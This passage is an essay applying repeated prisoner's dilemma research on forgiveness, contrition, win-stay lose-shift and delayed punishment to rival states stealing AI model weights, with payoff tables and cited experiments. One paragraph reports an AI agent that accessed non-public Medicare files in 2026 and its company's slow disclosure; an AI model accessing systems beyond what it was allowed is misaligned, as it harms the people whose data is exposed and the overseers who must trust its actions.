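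Across all conditions, the generous program earned only slightly more than the strict one, 7.97 guilders a round against 7.86, while the participants' earnings rose from about 7.7 to 8.8. That result would suit a state that wants restraint for its own sake, but not one that minds its rival doing better. In an earlier experiment, where some errors made gifts larger than intended, the generous program attracted no more cooperation than the strict one. The researchers suspect that these favourable errors had reduced the need for generosity. The algebra of missed thefts is consistent with this, since an unnoticed theft has the same effect as a forgiven one.

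In *Promoting Cooperation and Trust in "Noisy" Situations* (2009), Klapwijk and Van Lange argue that generosity works by communicating trust, so the other side attributes the next mishap to error. Two further experiments supported this. Noise reduced trust as well as cooperation, and generous partners limited the damage better than tit-for-tat partners did.

This mechanism may fail between intelligence services. Participants could see that they had received a coin more than they gave, but a state whose rival quietly lets a theft pass can't tell whether the rival forgave the theft or never noticed it. The thief may well conclude that its methods are undetectable. To get credit for forgiving, the victim has to tell the thief that it knows about the theft, and perhaps reveal how it found out.

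The most detailed experiment is *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive* (Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber, 2012). At a Harvard laboratory, 384 subjects played repeated prisoner's dilemmas for money. Each match had a 7/8 chance of continuing after every round, so it lasted about eight rounds on average, and subjects then changed partners. In four groups, the computer reversed each intended move with probability 1/8, and the benefit of cooperation was 1.5, 2, 2.5 or 4 times its cost. Two more groups played at the highest ratio, one with an error rate of 1/16 and the other with no errors. Subjects learned when the computer had reversed their own move but not when it had reversed their partner's.

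When the ratio is 1.5, constant defection is the only equilibrium, meaning the only pattern of play in which neither side can gain by changing its strategy alone. Subjects cooperated in 32 per cent of rounds at that ratio. At the three higher ratios, cooperative equilibria exist, and subjects cooperated in 49 to 61 per cent of rounds.

Subjects in the noisy treatments with cooperative equilibria kept cooperating 63 to 77 per cent of the time just after a partner's first defection, against 13 to 42 per cent in comparable games without errors. Many wrote afterwards that they had given their partner the benefit of the doubt. Subjects were less willing to cooperate again once they had started punishing. With an error rate of 1/8, they returned to cooperation in 18 to 33 per cent of the rounds where they could have.

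This leniency seems to have protected cooperation from moderate noise. At the highest ratio, subjects cooperated in 78 per cent of rounds without errors and in 82 per cent when one move in sixteen went wrong. When one move in eight went wrong, cooperation fell to 59 per cent. Two tit-for-tat players would eventually drop to 50 per cent at either error rate.

Fudenberg and colleagues also estimated which of twenty strategies best fitted each subject's choices. In the three treatments with cooperative equilibria and an error rate of 1/8, lenient strategies accounted for 60 to 63 per cent of subjects, strict tit-for-tat for only 6 to 9 per cent, and win-stay, lose-shift for none. A check that allowed for random forgiveness suggested that most of the leniency came from subjects who counted defections over several rounds. The experiment is therefore better evidence for leniency than for generous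 tit-for-tat.

From these estimates the researchers simulated what each strategy would earn per match against the subjects as they actually played, with errors at 1/8.

| Benefit divided by cost | Tit-for-tat | Tit-for-two-tats | Always defect | Defect once, then tit-for-two-tats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 2.40 | 1.53 | 3.73 | 1.93 |
| 2 | 8.71 | 8.69 | 8.53 | 9.14 |
| 2.5 | 14.64 | 14.65 | 11.33 | 14.87 |
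| 4 | 29.01 | 29.67 | 21.04 | 29.73 |

At each of the three higher ratios, the highest-earning strategy that anyone used was lenient. At a ratio of 2, that strategy was also unforgiving. It ignores a single bad round but never cooperates again after two in a row, and it earned 9.03. Leniency clearly beat constant defection when cooperation was worth a lot, but it earned only 0 to 4 per cent more than tit-for-tat. This may be partly because an echo has little time to do damage in a match of eight rounds, especially when the other player is lenient enough to end it. Longer rivalries should favour leniency more, unless the rival learns to exploit it.

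FORRT's page on *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive* lists one replication, which found a significant effect in the original direction. It was part of *Evaluating replicability of laboratory experiments in economics* (Camerer, Dreber and colleagues, 2016), which repeated 18 studies and reproduced 11 by this standard, with effects averaging 66 per cent of the original size. Anna Dreber co-wrote both papers. Passing one significance test does not confirm every percentage given here, but seven of the 18 studies did not pass.

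### A rival that looks for the limit

The last column of the payoff table shows a weakness that hardly any subjects exploited. At ratios of 2.5 and 4, a player would have earned the most by defecting in the first round, assuming the partner would let it go, and then playing tit-for-two-tats. At a ratio of 2, a similar opening followed by a more patient but unforgiving strategy would have earned the most. Some subjects reported a related trick, cooperating first and then defecting in the hope that the partner would blame the computer, but they made up an estimated 2 per cent of subjects at most.

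Students in a 90-minute session, who took 1.3 seconds on average over each decision, had little chance to learn what their partners would tolerate. A state faces the same rival for decades and employs people to study it. It can begin with a small theft, see what happens, and try a larger one. Against tit-for-two-tats, a few such tests would reveal that it can steal every second month without retaliation. Fudenberg and colleagues found that a player who alternates between cooperating and defecting can exploit a population of tit-for-two-tats players at every ratio they tried.

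Random forgiveness is much harder to exploit by probing. If q is below the limit, the thief loses more than it gains from each theft on average, whatever happened before, even if it learns the exact value of q. Three forgiven thefts in a row don't change the chance that a fourth will be forgiven. So although the possibility of probing is a strong objection to leniency, it is a fairly weak one to generosity, provided that the forgiving state has the numbers right.

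Estimates of the payoffs may be wrong because the gain from stealing varies. A rival's newest model may be worth far more than last year's, and the thief chooses when to steal. With δ at 0.9, strict tit-for-tat deters any theft that gains the thief less than 0.9b. Forgiving one theft in three lowers that threshold to 0.6b, so a rival can wait for opportunities worth between 0.6b and 0.9b and profit from thefts that strict tit-for-tat would have deterred. Forgiving one in ten lowers the threshold only to 0.81b.

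Missed thefts also count towards the allowance. If b is 3c, δ is 0.9 and a state misses half of the thefts against it, it can forgive at most about 26 per cent of those it notices. *Uncertainty and the Evolution of Cooperation* reaches a general version of this result for tournaments, where imperfect monitoring creates "a sharp trade-off between cooperativeness and unexploitability".

A probing rival can also imitate accidents. If A forgives more readily when a theft looks like the work of a contractor who never received an order, B has a reason to use contractors and to lose track of its orders. A can remove that incentive by keeping q fixed whatever the excuse, but it then punishes real accidents as often as deliberate thefts. Given these uncertainties, a state facing a capable rival would do better to forgive about one theft in ten than to forgive at a rate near the theoretical maximum,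 although each accident would then set off nine reprisals on average instead of two.

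## The case for rules that correct a mistake: contrition and win-stay, lose-shift

A state that forgives at a fixed rate treats a theft by a contractor acting alone the same as a theft ordered by its rival's government, because it can't tell them apart, though the rival usually can. Contrite tit-for-tat uses the rival's knowledge by having the side that made the mistake accept one reprisal without retaliating. Under win-stay, lose-shift, neither side considers fault. Each repeats or changes its last move based only on how that move turned out, and both are holding back again two months after an accident.

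### Contrition and good standing

In *Equal Pay for all Prisoners / The Logic of Contrition*, Boerlijst, Nowak and Sigmund (1997) credit contrite tit-for-tat to Robert Sugden, who published it in 1986. Each player is in good or bad standing, which can change every round. A player who cooperates is in good standing, whatever came before. A player who defects stays in good standing if, in the previous round, it was in good standing and the other player was not. Any other defection leaves it in bad standing. Contrite tit-for-tat cooperates unless it is in good standing and the other player is in bad standing.

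If A and B both follow this rule and B's contractor steals in month 2, the months run as follows.

| Month | A | B | A's standing | B's standing | A's payoff | B's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Holds back | Holds back | Good | Good | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | Holds back | Steals (by accident) | Good | Bad | 0 | 5 |
| 3 | Steals | Holds back | Good | Good | 5 | 0 |
| 4 | Holds back | Holds back | Good | Good | 3 | 3 |

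Up to month 3, these moves are the same as under strict tit-for-tat. In month 4, a strict B would answer A's reprisal, but a contrite B holds back, because A had good reason to steal and so kept its good standing. Each side earns 5 points instead of 6 over months 2 and 3, and both then hold back again. If each state does the opposite of what it intended 1 per cent of the time, each holds back in about 98 per cent of months, slightly more than when they forgive one theft in three.

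Gevers's *Effects of Noise on Cooperation in Harsh Environments* describes the same rule as three states of mind: content, provoked and contrite. A contrite player becomes content again only after it has managed to cooperate. So if the contractor stays in A's network for six months, B remains in the wrong for all six, and A steals every month from the second to the seventh. Then both stop, whereas strict tit-for-tat players would keep retaliating against each other.

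Both sides also have good reason to follow the rule. In month 3, A earns 5 by stealing from a rival that is holding back, and peace follows in month 4 either way, so A would rather punish than forgive. B could refuse its punishment by stealing again in month 3, which would earn it 1 point instead of 0, but it would still be in bad standing and face the same choice a month later. Delaying the punishment by a month gains B nothing if S + δR ≥ P + δS, which requires a discount factor δ of at least 1/3 with the fixed payoffs and at least c/b in the donation game.

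B might steal on purpose and then act contrite. B would earn 5 and then 0, instead of 3 and 3, and would gain nothing once δ reaches 2/3. The same threshold applies to a single theft against strict tit-for-tat, and in the donation game it is again c/b. Contrition therefore deters theft as well as strict tit-for-tat does, whereas forgiving one theft in three lowers the thief's expected loss by a third.

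A rule is evolutionarily stable if, once everybody uses it, a rare newcomer with a different rule does worse. Boyd (1989) proved in *Mistakes allow evolutionary stability in the repeated prisoner's dilemma game* that when mistakes are always possible, a rule can be stable in this sense provided that it is the best response to itself after every possible sequence of moves. Constant defection meets this condition, and so does a modified tit-for-tat. Strict and generous tit-for-tat do not, because under either rule a player would often do better to leave a defection unpunished.

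The rule does require a long memory. In an echo of alternating thefts, only the side that began it is in bad standing, but both sides' recent moves look alike. Boerlijst and colleagues point out that a record of any fixed number of recent moves can't replace standing, because the first theft may have happened before the record begins. Intelligence services with decades of mutual grievances may not agree on a starting point.

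### Win-stay, lose-shift

A player using win-stay, lose-shift repeats its last move after a payoff of 5 or 3 and changes it after a payoff of 1 or 0. The player therefore cooperates whenever both sides made the same move in the previous round. The rule is also called Pavlov, a reference to conditioning. Kraines and Kraines (1993), in *Learning to cooperate with Pavlov*, compare the rule to the way many animals learn from reward and punishment.

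| Month | A | B | A's payoff | B's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Holds back | Holds back | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | Holds back | Steals (by accident) | 0 | 5 |
| 3 | Steals | Steals | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | Holds back | Holds back | 3 | 3 |

A did badly in month 2, so it switches to stealing. B gained from its accidental theft, so it steals again, this time on purpose. Both then do badly and switch back. Neither has to know who was at fault, or even that there was a mistake.

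But the cost falls entirely on the victim. Over months 2 and 3, A earns 1 point instead of 6, while B earns 6, as much as two months of peace would have brought. If an accidental theft costs B nothing, neither does a deliberate one, and a B that discounts the future at all comes out ahead. Win-stay, lose-shift deters theft only if

T + δP < R + δR.

For a very patient player this means 2R > T + P, which the payoffs of 5, 3 and 1 just fail to satisfy. In the donation game the condition becomes

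δ > c/(b − c),

and since δ is below 1, b must be more than twice c. With b at three times c, δ must exceed 1/2, compared with 1/3 under tit-for-tat. A detection lag makes the gap wider. If δ is 0.9 a month, win-stay, lose-shift deters theft with a lag of up to six months, while strict and contrite tit-for-tat can manage ten.

Kim, Choi and Baek (2021), in *Win-Stay-Lose-Shift as a self-confirming equilibrium in the iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, compared all sixteen rules that pick a definite move on the basis of the previous round. Against a rival known to play win-stay, lose-shift, the best reply is the same rule if b is more than 2c, and constant defection if b is less than 2c. They also considered an observer who has seen almost nothing but cooperation, and so can't tell win-stay, lose-shift from unconditional cooperation or from a rule that defects only after mutual defection. If the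 observer thinks these three equally likely, it will adopt win-stay, lose-shift only when b is more than 4.5c. Otherwise it does better, in expectation, with a rule that defects in every round except after mutual defection. A long peace can therefore tempt a rival to defect, because the record doesn't show how the other side would respond.

If win-stay, lose-shift defects by accident against a player that cooperates unconditionally, the defection goes unpunished. It therefore keeps defecting until another mistake by either side returns it to cooperation. With rare errors it spends half its time cooperating and half defecting, and averages 4 points to its partner's 1.5. Kraines and Kraines describe Pavlov as unforgiving because it exploits altruists until mutual defection punishes it. Against a constant defector, win-stay, lose-shift offers cooperation again after each round of mutual defection,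 so the defector exploits it every second round. It averages 0.5 points, half of what tit-for-tat gets.

Win-stay, lose-shift also depends on both sides moving at once. If they take turns, B's accidental theft leads A to steal, B then stops, A continues because stealing has just benefited it, and B starts again. From there each steals on two of every three turns until another mistake occurs. Zagorsky, Reiter and colleagues (2013), in *Forgiver triumphs in alternating Prisoner's Dilemma*, calculated what 26 simple rules earn against one another over 100 rounds of turn-taking, with 5 per cent errors and b at 3c. Unbroken cooperation without errors would earn each player 200 points. Two win-stay, lose-shift players earned 106.5 each, hardly more than two tit-for-tat players at 104.5. Two players using Forgiver, which punishes a defection once and then cooperates whatever the other side does,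 earned 174.8. Contrition works better than win-stay, lose-shift when sides take turns, and in Boerlijst and colleagues' turn-taking simulations every population settled on contrite tit-for-tat or close relatives of it.

### Why a tournament and evolution gave different winners

Wu and Axelrod entered generous tit-for-tat, contrite tit-for-tat and win-stay, lose-shift in Axelrod's second tournament. According to Hutter (2023), in *Balancing Cooperativeness and Adaptiveness in the (Noisy) Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, the three strategies faced the original 63 programs, including one that moved at random, and each move had a 1 per cent chance of being reversed. Generosity and contrition did well, but win-stay, lose-shift did poorly. Wu and Axelrod also ran an ecological simulation, in which successful programs become more common over time. They concluded that generosity works very well against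 players who have not adapted to noise, contrition works even better against players who have, and win-stay, lose-shift is "not robust".

The long-run payoffs when simple rules play each other explain much of this. The table gives the average payoff per round when players rarely make mistakes in carrying out a move, using single-round payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0.

| Rule | Against its own copy | Against strict tit-for-tat | Against a constant defector | Against an unconditional cooperator |
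|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict tit-for-tat | 2.25 | 2.25 | 1 | 3 |
| Generous tit-for-tat (forgives 1 in 3) | 3 | 3 | 0.67 | 3 |
| Contrite tit-for-tat | 3 | 2.56 | 1 | 3 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 3 | 2.25 | 0.5 | 4 |

Strict tit-for-tat here represents players who have not adapted. A contrite player ends the feuds that its own mistakes start. But when a strict partner makes the mistake, the contrite player punishes it, the partner retaliates, and the feud continues. A generous player ends both kinds of feud, so generosity is the better rule among mostly strict reciprocators. When both players are contrite, each corrects its own mistakes and neither has to tolerate any theft.

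Win-stay, lose-shift does no better against strict tit-for-tat than tit-for-tat does, because a mistake sends the pair into a three-round loop in which one defects, then both do, then the other does. It also does worst of the four rules against a constant defector. It comes out ahead only against players that never retaliate, and Axelrod's entrants had no reason to submit many of these.

In later tests with more strategies, others have outscored both contrition and simple generosity. Hutter tried strategies against the 239 in the Axelrod software library at noise levels of up to 10 per cent. Contrite and generous tit-for-tat both scored lower than a version that overlooks unprovoked defections unless they are more frequent than the noise would explain. The highest scores went to strategies that model their opponent and adapt to it.

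Evolutionary studies reached nearly the opposite conclusion about win-stay, lose-shift. In *Tit-for-tat or win-stay, lose-shift?*, Imhof, Fudenberg and Nowak (2007) report that it displaced tit-for-tat in most of Nowak and Sigmund's 1993 simulations. In their own model, everyone in a population plays everyone else and occasionally makes mistakes. Higher earners are more likely to reproduce, each offspring replaces a randomly chosen member, and an offspring occasionally adopts a different strategy. They looked for the strategy that a large population settles on when such mutations are rare.

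A population of constant defectors, unconditional cooperators and tit-for-tat players ended up defecting. Tit-for-tat can displace the defectors, but unconditional cooperators do no worse among tit-for-tat players and can spread by chance, and then defectors return to exploit them. Unconditional cooperators can't spread this way among win-stay, lose-shift players, who exploit them. When Imhof and colleagues replaced tit-for-tat with win-stay, lose-shift, the new strategy took over if b was more than three times c and evolutionary pressure was weak. With all four strategies present, win-stay, lose-shift took over whenever b was more than twice c. Tit-for-tat never took over, but it lowered the threshold by displacing the defectors, which win-stay, lose-shift is bad at doing.

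In a population of 10,000, win-stay, lose-shift had a long-run share of 96.5 per cent when b was 2.5c, but constant defection had 92 per cent when b was 2c. When Imhof and colleagues added a generous tit-for-tat that forgives one defection in ten, this new strategy had the largest share at 2c, with 67 per cent, while win-stay, lose-shift still had the largest share at 2.5c.

The two kinds of study reach different results largely because the rules face different opponents. Wu and Axelrod tested rules against programs that people had written for a tournament without noise, including some that would always take advantage of a generous offer. In the evolutionary models, the constant defectors die out, and after that win-stay, lose-shift mostly meets itself, earning 3, or unconditional cooperators, earning 4. A state with one rival can't count on that rival disappearing, so it should care more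 about how a rule does against the rivals it might plausibly have. Wu and Axelrod's study seems the better guide to that.

Contrition was also missing from Imhof and colleagues' four strategies. Boerlijst and colleagues let rules that use standing compete with rules that don't, with one mistaken move in a thousand, and started 100 simulations from a population of constant defectors. Contrite tit-for-tat or close relatives won 71 runs, even though the payoff for defecting against a cooperator was 3.5, low enough for win-stay, lose-shift to be stable. Win-stay, lose-shift and its relatives won 20 runs, and an inefficient rule that cooperates only when in bad standing won the other nine. With a payoff of 5.5, contrite rules won 79 runs and win-stay, lose-shift won none. In Gevers's simulations on a grid, contrite behaviour did best when mistakes were frequent or when more of the other players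 might defect.

The two rules work badly together. Suppose A is contrite and B plays win-stay, lose-shift. B steals by accident in month 2 and does well, so it steals again in month 3, when A retaliates. B stops in month 4, but A is still punishing the theft of month 3. B loses that month, so it steals again in month 5, when A has returned to restraint. Each state then steals in two months out of three until another mistake occurs, and in the long run each averages 2.33 points instead of 3. Two governments that each adopted a sensible rule for correcting mistakes could still get stuck in a feud if their rules differed.

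### False accusations and unnoticed thefts

All these results assume implementation errors. Contrition fails after a false alarm. Suppose B held back in month 2 but A believes that B stole. A steals in month 3 and considers itself in good standing. B, having done nothing wrong, sees the theft as unprovoked and retaliates in month 4, also considering itself in good standing. A takes this as a second offence. Boerlijst and colleagues find that the two players then alternate thefts just as strict tit-for-tat players do, averaging (T + S)/2, or 2.5 points.

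A second false alarm can leave both players stealing. Suppose that A is stealing in what it regards as a reprisal, and wrongly believes that B is stealing too. Next month A punishes B for the imaginary theft and B punishes A for the real one. Each believes that it is in good standing and the other is not, so each keeps stealing while it waits for the other to make amends. If every theft comes to light, neither ever stops. With false alarms at 1 per cent a month, contrite players reach this deadlock after about 150 months on average, the same as strict tit-for-tat players.

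Misattribution has the same effect, because B is also innocent when A blames it for an outsider's theft. Contrition would help only if B accepted punishment for something it did not do, which is closer to generosity.

Win-stay, lose-shift handles false alarms much better. If A wrongly believes that B stole in month 2, A steals in month 3, both steal in month 4, and both hold back in month 5. With false alarms at 1 per cent a month and no other errors, each state holds back in about 97 per cent of months. The two states can return to restraint without establishing who was right or agreeing on what happened.

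Win-stay, lose-shift works badly when thefts go unnoticed. A player can shift after a loss only if it knows that it lost, and the victim of a hidden theft believes it had a normal month. If a contractor for B steals from A without authorisation and A doesn't notice, A continues to hold back. B's government then adopts stealing as its policy because the first theft paid off, and it continues until A notices.

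In the earlier case, where each state misses half of the thefts against it and raises a false alarm in 1 per cent of quiet months, two tit-for-tat players hold back 98 per cent of the time, but two win-stay, lose-shift players do so only about 89 per cent of the time. Contrition does well when the only errors are accidents that the victim doesn't notice, because B knows what its contractor did, stops, and waits for a reprisal that never comes.

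Boerlijst and colleagues devised a rule, Prudent Pavlov, that copes with both mistaken acts and false alarms. It resembles win-stay, lose-shift, but after any defection it cooperates again only after two rounds of mutual defection. If A raises a false alarm in month 2, A steals alone in month 3, both steal in months 4 and 5, and both stop in month 6. The longer punishment also makes deliberate theft less attractive. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, ordinary win-stay, lose-shift never quite deters theft, but Prudent Pavlov does once δ is above about 0.62. In the donation game it can work for any b above 1.5c. A constant defector exploits it every third round, compared with every second round for ordinary win-stay, lose-shift. However, Prudent Pavlov still relies on each side noticing the other's thefts, and the two extra months of mutual theft would be hard to justify to a legislature.

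There is also little sign that people naturally play win-stay, lose-shift. Imhof and colleagues cite some experimental evidence for it, but in the noisy Harvard experiment of 2012 nobody seemed to play it once cooperation was worth sustaining.

### When the other side can see the intention

Both kinds of unfounded grievance would disappear if each side could see what the other had meant to do. Rand, Fudenberg and Dreber (2015), in *It's the thought that counts*, tested how people behave when they can see this. They used the same design as the 2012 experiment, with a 1/8 chance that the computer would reverse a move, but showed subjects both their partner's actual move and the intended one. They compared this treatment with games without errors and with the 2012 games in which intentions stayed hidden. The 338 subjects cooperated at these rates in the last four matches.

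| Benefit divided by cost | Errors, intentions hidden | Errors, intentions shown | No errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 32% | 60% | 49% |
| 4 | 59% | 75% | 78% |

Showing subjects what their partners had intended brought cooperation back to about the level without errors. The improvement was largest at the low ratio. Subjects also used simpler strategies, mostly looking back no further than the previous round. This suggests that subjects in the 2012 experiment looked back further because they were trying to work out what their partners meant.

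Most subjects responded to their partner's intention rather than the act. When the two differed, subjects' next move matched the intention 82 per cent of the time. At the low ratio, however, a strategy that counts accidental defections as defections fitted an estimated 15 per cent of subjects, although they could see that the defections were accidental. At the high ratio, 19 per cent seemed to use a tolerant strategy that also excused a partner who had tried to defect and failed. Subjects showed no sign of learning to ignore outcomes as the session went on. If the gains from restraint are small, a state may therefore face punishment for an accident even after proving that it was one.

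Proving that a violation was unintended is the harder problem. The computer reported intentions truthfully, so subjects could not lie about them, but a guilty government could also claim that its contractor acted against orders. Contrition has an advantage over an apology alone because a state that holds back while its rival retaliates takes a real loss. In the donation game it loses b, which is more than it gained from the theft whenever b exceeds c.

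That loss is also a reason to keep quiet. Suppose A misses half of all thefts. If B stops stealing and tells nobody, it will face a reprisal only half the time, and confessing would make one far more likely. But if A discovers the theft months later, B's silence will look like concealment, and by the time A retaliates, B's government may no longer remember what it is being punished for. If B admits the theft early, both sides know what the reprisal is for and when to expect it, which is most useful when detection is slow.

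The party that can be contrite about an implementation error may learn of it late and then take weeks to admit it. On 18 June 2026 an AI agent belonging to OpenAI opened non-public files of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI knew about it in August but did not tell the Australian government until 10 September, 84 days after the access. On 6 October it admitted that it had responded poorly. If Australian officials had discovered the access in July, OpenAI could not have told them that it was an accident, because it did not yet know about it. By the beginning of September, OpenAI knew and had still not told them. The case involved a company and a state, not two rivals restraining each other by the threat of retaliation in kind, so it does not test whether contrition can end a feud.

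Two rival states would need a channel for such admissions. On 25 September 2026, after a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel with China for AI incidents. Axios and Reuters reported that month that the next exchange between the two governments was due by November. In principle, B could use such a channel to tell A privately that an AI agent or a contractor had gone astray, before A found the evidence and retaliated. This would also spare B a public confession.

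The channel would be much less useful after a false alarm, because B could only send a denial, and A would expect a guilty B to send one too. Even a true admission harms B, since it reveals that B had a way into A's systems and may lead A to close it. B will accept that harm more readily to admit that an AI agent entered the wrong network by mistake than to admit stealing weights. A confession about weights would also raise the question of whether B had deleted its copy, and A would have no easy way to check.

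## The case for waiting before responding

Contrition works only if the side that made a mistake knows about it and accepts the reprisal. A state that can't count on this can still wait for more evidence before it retaliates. A reprisal deters less the later it comes, but *Delayed-response strategies in repeated games with observation lags* (Fudenberg, Ishii and Kominers, 2014) shows that cooperation can survive late evidence if the players are patient enough and time their responses properly.

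### A separate answer for each month

Suppose A and B always learn within three months what the other did, and each expects the other to answer a theft exactly four months after it happened. Like any other lag, this wait splits the game into separate, interleaved games, or threads, in this case four. Months 1, 5, 9 and 13 form one thread. In each thread, all the evidence about one move arrives before the next move.

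If the lag before a reprisal is unplanned, the victim has to guess what the reprisal is for. With a fixed wait of four months, B knows that a theft by A in month 5 is retaliation for month 1, and can check what its own contractors were doing then.

Fudenberg, Ishii and Kominers call such rules delayed-response strategies. They prove that any outcome sufficiently patient players can sustain without a lag remains sustainable with one, as long as the lag has a known upper limit. The proof covers both accurate and inaccurate evidence. A fixed wait doesn't remove noise. If the evidence is still wrong after four months, a mistake starts an echo within its thread, where the states still need generosity or some other remedy.

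Deterrence requires more patience when the response is delayed. The condition is the same as for any other lag of L months, δ^L ≥ c/b, and the table gives the lowest monthly δ that meets it.

| Months before the answer (L) | b = 1.5c | b = 3c | b = 10c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.56 |
| 13 | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.84 |
| 24 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.91 |

In these requirements, δ has to cover both a preference for having things sooner and the chance that the arrangement ends before the response comes, because one side pulls decisively ahead or a new government abandons restraint. The preference alone would make the requirements mild. When b is 3c, a government that discounts at 5 per cent a year could wait more than 20 years. But an 8 per cent chance each month that the arrangement ends lowers δ to 0.92 on its own, which limits the wait to thirteen months.

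A third party that sees moves sooner can reduce the patience required. Kinateder's *Delayed Perfect Monitoring in Repeated Games* (2009) analyzes a three-player prisoner's dilemma in which players defect for good once they learn of any defection. If everyone sees every move immediately, cooperation requires a δ of at least 1/3. If two of the players see each other's moves one period late, those two need a δ of 0.414. They never need more than 1/2, however long the lag, because the third player sees each of them immediately and starts the punishment. For two states on their own, the δ required approaches 1 as the lag grows.

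### The thief's free moves

A four-month wait lets B steal four times before A's first reply, but B still loses overall. With δ at 0.9 and b at 3c, four thefts in a row bring B gains worth 3.4c at the start. If A then answers each theft with one of its own, in months 5 to 8, B's losses are worth 6.8c. This is because each theft belongs to its own thread, in which B loses more than it gains. At these values, once the wait reaches eleven months, B gains from a single theft and also from eleven in a row.

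This defence depends on A answering every theft. If A responds to the whole series with a single reprisal, B loses only 2c and comes out ahead. A state that waits must therefore record every theft and be willing to steal for as many months as its rival did. Its legislature may find that hard to accept after a long delay, especially if the rival has since stopped.

The calculation also assumes that B has as much to lose in month 5 as it had in month 1. If B can take everything worth taking in four months, or gain a lead that A can't reverse, the later reprisals deter little and the objection is correct, whatever δ is.

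### Evidence that may never arrive

Real investigations have no guaranteed completion date. Suppose that each month A has a 20 per cent chance of discovering a given theft if it has not already done so. A sets a fixed wait, responds at the end if it has found evidence, and ignores any evidence that arrives later. With δ at 0.9 and b at 3c, a wait of two months is too short to deter B, because A will probably not have found anything yet. Waits of three to nine months deter theft, but ten months is too long.

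The best wait is five months, at which the thief's expected loss from a theft is 1.2c. If A responded whenever it found the evidence, the expected loss would be 1.9c. The fixed wait therefore weakens the deterrent by more than a third, but it lets B tell which month a reprisal is for. That seems worthwhile only if confusion over reprisals is a serious danger.

Fudenberg, Ishii and Kominers extend their result to two-player games in which the lag has no upper limit, provided that the evidence is almost always right when it arrives and the chance that it never arrives is small. The players space their threads far enough apart that evidence is seldom late, and they treat late evidence as though it had never arrived.

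B still doesn't know whether A has discovered the theft. The solution is to use strategies in which, at regular intervals, each player's best action is the same whatever it believes the other has seen. The proof shows that such strategies exist if the players are patient enough, but it gives no figure for how patient they must be or how much evidence can go missing.

Two further assumptions fit espionage badly. The first is that all evidence comes with a date, but an investigator who finds that somebody copied a set of weights "some time last year" can't assign the theft to a thread. The second is that the lags are random and independent of what the players do, but a spy can choose a slower and quieter method because it takes longer to detect.

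Communication helps when evidence is noisy but both sides eventually receive the same evidence. Suppose an inspector mails each state the same finding, and the mail is slow and unreliable. On a fixed date, each state announces what the finding said or that it has received nothing, and immediately hears the other's announcement. If the announcements conflict, or neither state has received anything, the two permanently stop cooperating in that thread. A state that lies therefore risks being exposed by the other's copy. This risk keeps both states honest as long as a state whose copy is missing can expect the other's to have arrived. It no longer does so if one accident at the inspector's office tends to destroy both copies.

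This result also covers more than two players, but it doesn't cover evidence that only one side could ever have, such as A's own network logs.

### Why reports in batches can help

Delay can improve cooperation. *Information and Timing in Repeated Partnerships* (Abreu, Milgrom and Pearce, 1991) compares three changes: a lower interest rate, shorter periods between decisions, and quicker reporting of accumulated information. With perfect monitoring, the three are equivalent. With imperfect monitoring, a lower interest rate always makes cooperation easier, but the other two changes make it harder when the interest rate is small.

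To see why, suppose an inspector issues a public finding each month, either clean or suspicious. The chance of a suspicious finding is 1/4 if neither state stole and 1/2 if either did, and the finding doesn't show which state stole. If b is 3c, mutual restraint is worth 2c a month to each state.

If the inspector reports monthly, one theft gains the thief c and adds 1/4 to the chance of a suspicious finding. Such a finding triggers a spell of mutual theft as punishment, and each state must lose 4c in that spell for the threat to deter theft. But two innocent states also face a 1/4 chance of that punishment every month, so each loses c a month on average, half of what restraint is worth.

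Now the inspector releases two months' findings together, and the states punish only if both are suspicious. The chance of that is 1/16 if nobody stole and 1/8 if somebody stole in one of the months, so the punishment must be a loss of 16c. Innocent states still lose c on average (1/16 of 16c), but only once every two months. Stealing in both months doesn't help the thief either, because it gains 2c but raises the chance of punishment to 1/4, which adds 3c to the expected loss.

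Evdokimov and Rahman (2014), in *Cooperative Institutions*, give formulas for this kind of scheme. Applied to the two states, they yield the following.

| Months in each batch | Average monthly payoff to a very patient state | Lowest monthly δ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1c | 0.80 |
| 2 | 1.5c | 0.92 |
| 3 | 1.67c | 0.98 |
| 4 | 1.75c | 0.99 |

Longer batches come closer to the full 2c but soon require players to be implausibly patient, because a punishment that almost never happens has to be enormous. In Evdokimov and Rahman's experiment, where a period lasted 0.15 seconds, batches of 20 would have required players patient enough for matches of more than 1,000 years. They describe a more practical rule, which punishes when over half the signals in a long batch are bad. Innocent players should expect about a quarter to be bad.

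Batching works only if neither state sees the findings early. If B learned that the first month's finding was clean, it would know that this batch could not trigger punishment, so it could steal freely in the second month. Both states must also receive the same findings at the same time, so that they start and end the punishment together.

A theft that only the thief knows about meets none of these conditions. B may be able to see from inside A's network whether anyone has noticed, and can stop or continue accordingly. A has no noisy findings to average out because it doesn't know about the theft. Discovering the theft late weakens deterrence without sparing any innocent party, unless A uses the time to gather more evidence.

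Whether to wait also depends on the kind of evidence. Wolitzky (2024), in *Repeated Games with Public Monitoring*, contrasts rare bad news, which becomes more frequent when someone cheats, with rare good news, which becomes less frequent. If players respond to each very short period separately and always punish both sides alike, they can sustain some cooperation with informative enough bad news, but none with good news. A short period without good news is almost as likely when everyone cooperates as when someone cheats, so punishing it would mean punishing nearly all the time. Two states that watch for alarms can therefore respond to each one, but two that rely on occasional proof of good behaviour need to let the evidence build up before responding.

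### Punishing once suspicion passes a set level

The best-known model of limited punishment after ambiguous evidence comes from the economics of cartels. In *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984), firms want to restrict output to keep the price up, but none can see how much the others produce. A low price may mean that a firm has cheated or that demand has fallen. The firms restrict output as long as the price stays above a set level. When it falls below that level, they compete for a fixed number of periods and then restrict output again.

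If the threat works, nobody cheats, and every price war follows a fall in demand. The firms can work this out but must still fight, because a cartel that excused low prices would give its members a reason to cheat.

Two states could do the same with a joint monthly count of unexplained security alarms. Suppose alarms occur independently, averaging two a month if both states hold back and five if one steals. The table shows how long each punishment must last at different trigger levels when δ is 0.9 and b is 3c.

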